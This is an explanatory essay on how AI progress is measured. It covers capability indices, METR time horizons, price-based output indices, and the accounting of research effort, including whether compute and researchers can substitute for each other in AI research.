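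Even the S-shaped curve is partly a convenience. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted unseen scores about as well as the curve did.

### What survives a change of scale

The table shows four imaginary models released a year apart. Each column restates the same information, so any one is enough to calculate the rest.

| Year | Index | Length of task completed | Score on one benchmark |
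|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 minutes | 38% |
| 1 | 110 | 16 minutes | 62% |
| 2 | 120 | 64 minutes | 82% |
| 3 | 130 | 256 minutes | 92% |

Progress is steady when measured on the index, accelerates when measured in minutes, and slows when measured on the benchmark. It is also steady when measured by the logarithm of the minutes.

The ranking of the models, the date on which one overtook another, and the compute needed to match a given model are the same in every column. The last of these matters most for attribution, because algorithmic efficiency compares the compute that two methods need to reach the same level, and relabelling that level affects both methods equally. In practice, though, researchers often assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Their result is independent of the scale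 only if they have measured how the old method improves with compute at the levels they are comparing.

Elasticities of capability, percentage growth rates and gradual accelerations all change with the scale used to measure capability. A sudden acceleration is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a score y is restated as h(y), its speed is multiplied by h′(y). Because y is almost the same just before and just after a sudden change, h′(y) cancels out of the ratio between the two speeds. A trend that abruptly doubles its slope on one scale therefore does so on every smooth restatement of that scale.

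Ho and colleagues found a break of this kind in April 2024, when the slope of their index rose from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. Epoch AI's later analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to the same month and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. But when Ho's team ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time.

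Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves by how well each predicted later data. It found acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

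The evidence therefore supports a real speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, at least in mathematics and programming. It doesn't show whether growth since then has been linear, exponential or faster.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a unit that people already understand. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, times them, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for an agent's chance of success:

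p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

- t is the time a person needs for the task.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the capability index again, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty. Human working time replaces the arbitrary anchor. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

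The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by letting difficulty follow a flexible curve, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. The flexible curve predicted unseen results better on all twelve measures. It is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

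The flat stretch could create a false acceleration. If ability grew steadily, the horizon would rise quickly while models passed through the flat stretch and more slowly afterwards. The best models passed through it between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, but growth stayed fast afterwards. METR puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7 at about one hour (Anthropic's figure is an hour and a half) and that of Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, at twelve hours. That is a doubling about every 3.3 months, compared with the long-run doubling time of 196 days, or more than six months, that Tadepalli takes from METR's data for 2019–2025. The flat stretch therefore can't fully explain the acceleration.

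### Saturation

Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon depends heavily on which tasks are included. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Four research-engineering tasks caused most of the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were probably genuine.

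Small changes like this have a large effect on the residual. A rise in the horizon from one hour to twelve implies a 60-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, using their elasticity of 0.454 and compute growth of fourfold a year. If the new horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, the gain is 19-fold. Neither figure is reliable as an annual rate, since each rests on two models, but dividing by an elasticity below one always magnifies errors in the horizon.

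The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this is strictly better performance. The fitted curve became steeper because there were no longer any failures on easy tasks. Human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably in the set partly because somebody overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

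These problems get worse as models approach the hardest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this helped only briefly. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated in spring 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. With an elasticity of 0.454, the top of that interval implies about 60 times as much effective compute as the bottom. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

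Saturation can also be mistaken for a slowdown in AI progress. If 3% of a test's questions are faulty, scores level off at about 97% however good the models become. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data and predicts a plateau in the near future, barring another breakthrough as large as reasoning. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The later Mythos result shows no sign of a plateau, but METR would have run out of tasks before one could appear.

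An index spreads the problem across many tests but doesn't eliminate it. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the data show only that the benchmark is hard, not how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

### Training to the test and narrow capability

Developers may train for the tests that outsiders use to judge them. Ho and colleagues looked for evidence of this by splitting recent benchmarks into those on which a leading company had published its own results and those on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to roughly two or three months of progress at the frontier. Random splits often produced gaps as large, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

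An effect of 0.12 units would still matter if it were real, because at the study's average slope for compute it corresponds to a doubling of effective compute. If a company began training for the tests between two models, a researcher comparing them would mistakenly double the residual. The study was also a weak test of cheating, because a company can train for a benchmark without publishing its score.

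One number can't describe models with different strengths, and training to the test is an extreme case of this problem. In Ho's data, Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a test of recognising places from photographs, while Google's Gemini models often showed the reverse. The index also depends on which benchmarks people happened to build. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without any change in the models.

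The choice of tests therefore affects the residual. Suppose a new post-training method improves programming as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but doesn't improve writing. An index of programming tests gives a gain of 10×, and one that weights the two subjects equally gives about 3×. Neither figure is the method's true efficiency, because the appropriate tests depend on the question being studied. Someone studying whether AI can speed up its own development would mainly want tests of AI research skill, while an economist would want tests of the tasks people pay for.

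Good scores on capability tests don't guarantee good work on real tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

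### From prices to quantities

Statisticians can use prices to measure output without deciding how much better one score is than another. They divide growth in spending by growth in a price index to get growth in quantity. If customers spend twice as much on AI while the price of a given quality falls to a tenth, they are buying 20 times as much.

Holding quality fixed is difficult. A matched-model index compares the price of exactly the same product in two periods. This works well for a tin of soup but would work badly for AI, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They instead release a better one at a similar price, or an equally good one at a lower price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of a closed model (one whose weights are not public), so a strict matched-model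 index would have shown almost no fall in prices.

A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what each level of quality costs at each date. Gundlach and colleagues used

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here price is the cost of running a whole benchmark, logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and t is the date in years. Prices at fixed quality change by a factor of e^(β₂) a year. This estimate uses the score only to hold quality fixed, but the regression assumes a particular relationship between score and price.

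### Korinek and McKelvey's index

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) applied this reasoning to the whole American AI sector. They estimated spending on computing from data centres' electricity use, the types of chip installed and the rental price of each type. This spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, about 2.4× a year. Because they had little data on how companies divide their compute, they assumed that half goes to running models for users (inference) and half to training and research.

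For inference, they sorted models into performance tiers and tracked the cheapest model in each on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. They compared each month with the one before and combined the tiers with a chained Fisher index. This applies the matched-model method to tiers instead of individual models, so the index falls when a new model offers the same tier of performance for less money.

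For the same level of performance, prices per token fell by 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But newer models write longer answers, and the length of answers to benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year. Korinek and McKelvey therefore divided 35 by 2.2 and got 16, which means the price per answer fell by 94% a year.

| Yearly change | Inference | Training and research |
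|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| Physical compute | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| Quality adjustment | 16× per dollar | about 2.8× per unit of compute |
| Quality-adjusted output | 39× | 8.9× |

Korinek and McKelvey calculated the training column by multiplying physical compute by an existing estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3× a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 regression. (The regression's eight-month halving time implies 2.8× a year.) The column therefore contains no new measurement of algorithmic progress, and citing its growth as evidence of better algorithms would be circular. The 2024 estimate's wide interval and possible selection bias also carry over.

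The combined figure is growth of more than 2,000% a year, or about 24-fold, which is the simple average of 39 and 8.9. If spending on the two parts were equal in both years, a Fisher index would give a lower figure, about 18-fold, because the fastest-growing part has become so much cheaper. The choice of formula changes the headline number but not the conclusion that output grew enormously.

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) name algorithmic progress as the largest of three forces behind the growth, ahead of more data centres and better chips. For inference, dividing 39 by the growth in physical compute leaves another residual, about 12×, which includes everything else that lowered prices.

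Korinek and McKelvey's method also assumes that profit margins stayed constant, because it adjusts what companies spent on compute using the prices that customers paid. If companies used to charge twice their compute costs and now charge one and a half times, revenue has grown less than costs, and the method overstates growth in quantity by a third. Korinek and McKelvey think margins were fairly stable but acknowledge that they have little data.

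### What a price fall contains

Other estimates of the yearly fall in price are similar. Gundlach and colleagues found a yearly fall of 5- to 10-fold between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Studies of prices per token have found falls of up to 1,000-fold, partly because they ignore the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

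Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, so they assumed that competition keeps its price close to cost. They treated the faster price fall among all models as the effect of growing competition, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware:

| Yearly price fall | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Competition mathematics (mock AIME) |
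|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Due to competition and thinner margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Due to cheaper chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The remainders agree closely, but their 90% intervals run from about 1.5× to 7× and 1.4× to 8×. The remainders also depend on which models are in the sample. The table covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With all open-weight models included, the science remainder falls to 0.85×, meaning no progress, and the mathematics remainder falls to 1.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the developers of the added models had different goals, such as speed. But selecting the cheapest models also favours those with unusually low prices or lucky scores, as happens when researchers track the least compute needed for a task.

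Separating the effects of competition and innovation on prices matters for forecasting. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that price cuts from competition stop once prices reach the competitive level, while innovation could continue.

Even a perfect estimate of the remainder would not measure A, the efficiency of training. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual so that it matches a larger one. Training then takes more compute, but each answer costs less to produce, so the price falls while training efficiency stays the same or gets worse. Distillation also lowers prices, and those prices don't reflect the teacher's compute. The 3× from prices and the 3× from the 2024 training regression therefore estimate different things, and their agreement is weak evidence for either.

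Prices fall at very different rates across the market. In Gundlach's data, the cost of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. But the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

Part of the apparent improvement in technology therefore comes from spending more to run the models. Among the cheapest models for their quality, the log-odds of a correct science answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with the cost of running the test held fixed. In mathematics, most of the improvement remained under the same comparison. A researcher who compares scores without fixing the running budget will credit training methods with gains that came from spending more on each answer.

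### New goods and economic value

A price index can't directly record the arrival of something that nobody could buy before. Suppose a person charges $200 for a legal task that no model could do last year, and a model now does it for $2. Korinek and McKelvey's index adds a new tier only in the month after it appears, so it misses the drop from $200 to $2 and records only later price drops. They cite Jerry Hausman's 1999 finding that official American statistics overstated telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones.

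Economists can fill in a new product's missing earlier price by estimating the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. For work that people already do, the wage gives a rough upper limit on that price. No wage exists for tasks that nobody did before, and these may account for much of the value of each year's best models. Leaving new abilities out makes the index understate growth.

Benchmark quality can push the estimate in the opposite direction. If a model already summarises a user's emails well enough, a higher science score doesn't help that user, but moving to a higher tier at the same price is still counted as buying more output. Even when the price genuinely falls, value grows by less than quantity, because a customer who used to buy one report for $16 and now buys sixteen for the same money was probably already buying the most useful one.

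Korinek and McKelvey's figures show how far quantity and value can diverge. They define AI GDP as the value that AI computation adds, after subtracting purchases such as electricity and human labour. They put it at about $250 billion for 2025 in current dollars, but at $31 trillion in 2023 prices, roughly the size of the American economy. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It* recommends treating such growth as a signal of productive capacity instead of ordinary GDP or welfare growth, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. As an upper bound, they calculate that American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed directly into final goods.

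## Measuring research effort

A developer pays for better algorithms as well as for training runs. It hires researchers, sets chips aside for experiments and runs AI agents that write code and analyse results. If its algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, the outlook for the next year depends on whether it doubled these inputs or increased them tenfold. Economists define research productivity as the ratio of new ideas to the effort that produced them. Calculating it for AI requires a measure of effort that combines people and chips.

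### Research productivity and the return to research

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues set the pattern for this work with a 2020 study of whether ideas were getting harder to find. One of their cases was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That number grew about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by effort, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its early-1970s level.

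Erdil and colleagues describe such cases with a version of Jones's 1995 model:

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- g_A is the growth rate of A, which can be algorithmic efficiency or any other measure of technology.
- R is research effort.
- λ is the effect of adding effort at a given moment. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β is how fast further improvement gets harder as A rises.
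- θ is a constant.

Growth stays steady only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so that λ × g_R = β × g_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

This ratio, the return to research (r), is easy to confuse with research productivity. For Moore's law, effort grew about 7% a year, so r was about 5. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings in the number of transistors, even though a researcher in 2014 contributed far less to the growth rate than one in 1971. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, research productivity falls by two-thirds a year and r is 1. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1 in their calibration.

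Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives r only when growth is steady. Suppose a company with a true r of 1 has been tripling its effort every year, then starts increasing it 3.7-fold a year. In this model, efficiency at first keeps growing at the old rate, so the ratio drops to 0.84. A researcher could mistake this delay for a worsening return. This problem is relevant to AI now because the use of AI agents in research has recently grown so fast.

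### Choosing what to count

It is often unclear whose effort to include. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues consider counting either the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. Suppose efficiency grows 40% a year, while the narrow group grows 20% and the broad group 10%. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth then gives a return of 2 for the narrow group and 4 for the broad one. Narrow counts usually grow faster when a field is young because they start from a lower base.

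Counting only people also misses the growth in computing power available for experiments. Bloom's team had to abandon many cases because they couldn't match inputs to outputs. The price of light, for example, fell because of research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and the team didn't know how to add up all the relevant work.

The data can rarely settle which measure of research effort to use. Erdil and colleagues propose a minimum test for any series of research inputs: it should predict progress better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). In practice, often no series passes. Progress also comes in jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a neural network, so a simple ratio of growth rates can depend heavily on the years chosen. Erdil's team developed statistical models that allow for jumps. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute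 Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, interpret the results for software as mixed evidence that r may exceed 1.

The boundary is just as hard to draw for AI companies. They learn from published papers, rumours and each other's models, so a company's efficiency can grow because of research that a rival paid for. Dividing that growth by the company's own effort overstates the return on that effort. Using the whole industry's effort would avoid this, but it would count the same work repeatedly when companies rediscover a method in secret.

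### An index built from costs

Cunningham and colleagues combine three inputs into research effort. These are human researchers (L), experimental compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI agents for research (K):

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

Each S is an input's share of research spending, and each g is a growth rate. The shares serve as weights because they equal elasticities when a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs.

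Cost shares don't work for capability because nobody can say when a model is twice as capable. This is less of a problem for research effort, because economists can choose the units of R so that doubling every input doubles R. If twice the effort produces less than twice the progress, λ accounts for the shortfall. Using a single index also requires assuming that people, chips and agents all interact with existing knowledge in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues need this assumption to predict the effects of AI research from the history of human research. It would fail if agents were good at finding easy improvements but little help with the rest.

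Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on research. Over the next year, pay per researcher rises 30% and the price of compute falls 25%:

| Input | Spending, year 0 | Growth in quantity | Spending, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | $35m | 2× | $91m |
| Experimental compute | $55m | 3.3× | $136m |
| AI inference | $10m | 10× | $75m |
| Total | $100m | – | $302m |

With the year 0 shares of 35%, 55% and 10%, the growth of effort is

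0.35 × ln 2 + 0.55 × ln 3.3 + 0.10 × ln 10 = 1.13

so effort grows e^1.13, or 3.1-fold. By year 1 the shares have become 30%, 45% and 25%. With these weights, the same growth in quantities gives 3.7-fold. A Törnqvist index averages the two sets of shares and gives 3.4-fold. AI inference accounts for 20% of the logarithmic growth with the old shares and 44% with the new ones, so the result depends heavily on the input that outsiders know least about.

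Cunningham and colleagues also give a method that doesn't require quantities:

g_R = g_spending − g_prices

The laboratory's spending grew 3.02-fold. Its input prices, weighted by average shares, fell 10.3%, and dividing 3.02 by 0.897 again gives 3.4. The right price index is hard to find. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which is reasonable when most of the money is spent on people. Here that would give growth of only 2.3-fold, because it ignores the falling price of compute. Dividing by the price of compute alone would give 4.0-fold. If algorithmic efficiency tripled that year, the return to research would be 1.3 with the wage index, 0.8 with the compute index and 0.9 with the share-weighted index.

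No existing price index fits AI research. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Software Eating the World?* that no official index captures even the falling price of AI services. They built an experimental index, but it covers what customers buy from AI companies. A research index would instead need to track wages for researchers of constant skill and prices for the chips that companies use for experiments.

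### What is known about the inputs

Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They would prefer a count of researchers and engineers by seniority, because total headcount includes salespeople and lawyers. If a company hires sales staff faster than researchers, the total overstates the growth of research labour.

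The figure used for compute growth is an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. An individual company's experimental compute may grow at a different rate. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8-fold increase. If compute prices fell 25% between those years, the 2025 spending would buy 2.4 times as much compute as the 2024 spending.

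More is known about how companies divide their compute. In 2025 Epoch AI used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate how OpenAI split its 2024 compute spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute, because it was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute, or $5 billion on training and research together.

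Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released between April 2024 and March 2025, a window shifted by one quarter because companies release models after training them. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, so about 90% of the $5 billion was spent on other things. This split is approximate because the documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the rest of the year.

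Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
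|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share, 22.6%, depends largely on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. A company that copies methods from the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not.

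The spending that did not go into final runs includes small experiments, synthetic data and full-sized models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu also warn that research probably uses chips less efficiently than final training does, because chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs. A company that spends nine times as much on experiments as on final training may therefore perform fewer than nine times as many operations in them. Idle time doesn't affect the cost shares, since the company pays for idle chips too, but it does affect the growth of experimental compute if engineers learn to keep the chips busier.

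There is less evidence on salaries. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI took staff costs, including pay in shares, from the two Chinese companies' accounts. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half. Excluding the estimated cost of final runs, staff made up about 30% of the total at both companies. That share overstates researchers' pay because it includes all employees. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses in 2025. Together they came to $2.9 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for research compute.

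The largest gap in the data is spending on AI inference for research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but OpenAI didn't publish the share itself. Because it can't exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the start, so omitting it from an index for OpenAI's earlier years makes little difference. By July 2026 it could have been 2% or 50%, which would lead to very different estimates of the company's research effort. Company totals, such as the one for the first half of the year in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), are of limited use because the index requires separate amounts for experiments and research agents.

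### Where cost shares mislead

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in stock. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up only 40% of their total pay. If a company spends $20 million on researchers' salaries and $80 million on research compute, researchers appear to account for 20% of the cost, but including another $30 million in stock raises this to 38%. If the staff doubles and compute grows 3.3-fold, this correction lowers the estimated growth of research effort from 3.0-fold to 2.7-fold. The correction is modest because the two inputs grow at fairly similar rates, and it would be zero if they grew at the same rate. Accountants usually value stock at its price on the day the company grants it, so after a steep rise in that price, the recorded cost can be far below the cost of hiring the same people now.

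A chip shortage can make cost shares understate compute's contribution to research. Suppose researchers account for 35% of costs and compute for 65%, and the last dollar spent on compute adds twice as much research as the last dollar spent on researchers, but the company can't get any more chips. The elasticities are then in the ratio 35 to 130, which gives compute a weight of 79% rather than 65%. Scarce researchers can cause the reverse error. If hiring one more top researcher means raising everybody's pay, a company will stop hiring while another researcher would still add more than their own salary. The large markup charged by Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, doesn't distort the shares on its own, because the developer pays the full price and decides how many chips to buy accordingly.

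Research teams inside a company don't buy their chips. Managers allocate them from a stock that the company ordered long before, often at a price fixed in the contract. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more compute than it has already contracted for. If chips become scarcer after a company signs a contract, the contract price understates the cost of an experiment, which is what the company gives up by not using those chips to serve customers or renting them out. Market rents would be a better measure than old contract prices, and some chips are rented. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. However, a company that rations chips internally may value them at more than the market rent.

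Some research spending produces results only years later. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this general pattern the productivity J-curve. When firms adopt a major technology, they first spend heavily on reorganising their work. Because the accounts don't record the resulting asset, measured productivity falls at first and rises later. Bontadini and colleagues apply this argument to AI, since firms have to change their procedures before they can use it well.

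An AI laboratory can go through the same cycle. Suppose it spends $100 million a year on research, and one year uses $20 million of that to build automated tests and shared tools for its AI agents. An index based on spending shows no change in effort, although only $80 million went into finding better algorithms, so the laboratory's research productivity appears to fall by a fifth. When the tools begin to save time the next year, productivity appears to jump. Treating the $20 million as an investment and spreading it over the tools' useful life would remove much of this swing, but nobody knows how long such tools stay useful when the agents themselves change every few months.

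### The accounting-identity critique

Some economists have a more basic objection to estimating production functions from money values. Anwar Shaikh made it in 1974, and Jesus Felipe and John McCombie developed it over several decades. It starts from the fact that the value a business adds is always divided between labour and capital:

V = w × L + c × K

Here V is value added, w is the wage, L is labour, K is capital (not AI inference as above), and c is the income per unit of capital. This is true by definition, whatever the technology. In growth rates it becomes

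g_V = s_L × g_L + s_K × g_K + (s_L × g_w + s_K × g_c)

where s_L and s_K are the income shares. If the shares are roughly constant and the part in brackets grows smoothly, this looks exactly like a production function with steady technical progress. A regression will fit it almost perfectly and return the income shares as "elasticities", even if no such production function exists. Shaikh demonstrated the problem with invented data whose points spelled out the word "HUMBUG" on a graph. After he applied Solow's procedure, a standard production function fitted them very well. Solow replied that he had never offered his calculation as a test of the theory, because it assumes from the outset that inputs earn their marginal products.

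The critique applies to AI whenever researchers measure both sides of the production function in money. A production function fitted to Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP would tend to fit well for purely arithmetical reasons. The same would happen if researchers treated deflated research spending as the output of research and explained it with headcount and chips. The coefficients would be close to the cost shares and would not show that another chip leads to more discoveries.

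Algorithmic efficiency has a physical definition. Researchers estimate it from the compute that models need, and no accounting rule connects that compute to a company's payroll. The return to research, g_A / g_R, can therefore take any value. However, the weights inside R remain untested. They depend entirely on the assumption that companies choose their inputs well, and a good fit between spending and its own components can't confirm that assumption.

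### Can researchers replace compute?

Cost shares describe the importance of each input at the current mix. To know what happens when the mix changes a lot, economists need the elasticity of substitution, σ. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, the scarce input increasingly limits the result. The table extends the earlier example, using the year 0 cost shares and a function with constant σ:

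| σ | Effort after one year of the growth in the example | Effort if AI labour grows 1,000-fold and nothing else grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8× | 1.1× |
| 1 | 3.1× | 2.0× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 16.5× |

The value of σ matters little over one ordinary year but a great deal for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and a rapidly growing supply of AI labour.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate of this substitution existed for AI research, though inputs elsewhere in the economy often complement each other. Whitfill and Wu tried to supply one. They collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated

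ln(E / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / p)

E is research compute, L is headcount, w is the wage, p is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more compute per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so compute and researchers appear to be strong substitutes.

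Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. They replaced research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by training compute. This added the logarithm of training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In the theory, σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

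The estimates conflict because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and the largest training run becomes ten times as big. A frontier-sized experiment then costs five times as much. If a company keeps the same staff and runs the same number of these experiments, it uses ten times as much compute per employee. Counting operations suggests easy substitution, because the company bought ten times as much of an input when its price halved. But the company also ran just as many experiments when each became five times as expensive, which suggests that it had no substitute for them.

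The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no separate series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. Combining the two terms gives an equation for headcount in terms of training compute and relative prices, so the −0.10 means that headcount hardly responded to prices when training compute was held fixed. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but part of that fit comes from having training compute on both sides, much as in Shaikh's critique.

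Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, far more than one-third. The companies' own accounts probably include many experiments under "training". This error would be harmless if the ratio had stayed constant for a decade, because the regression's constant would absorb it, but nobody knows whether it did.

The 2.58 estimate also has problems. If that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate. Compute per employee and the relative price of labour both rose over the period, but companies had another reason to buy chips, because larger models performed better. Using data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar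 in every check they tried. The estimate for frontier experiments stays near or below zero in all of these checks, but every version has the same weakness in the data.

Some methods work differently at different scales, so a laboratory that tests data filters or architectures only on small models can choose the wrong ones. This suggests that research needs at least some large experiments. But it is also implausible that researchers and compute are perfect complements, because researchers learn a lot from small runs and better researchers can design more informative ones. Whitfill and Wu let researchers in their model extrapolate from smaller runs, say a thousandth of the frontier size, but treat their skill at extrapolating as fixed. If AI systems became better at extrapolating, the same chips would support more useful experiments.

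Whitfill and Wu also consider an AI that could fully replace human researchers while compute stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, algorithmic progress can accelerate without limit when the return to research is also above 1. If σ is below 1, it can do so only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier. They consider a negative β implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then also produce runaway progress. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model, so his estimate of how often self-sustaining acceleration occurs assumes that a shortage of experiments never holds research back.

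## Accounting for AI that improves AI

A laboratory hires researchers and buys chips, but it makes its own AI agents, and it makes better ones whenever its algorithms improve. One input to research is therefore partly a product of earlier research.

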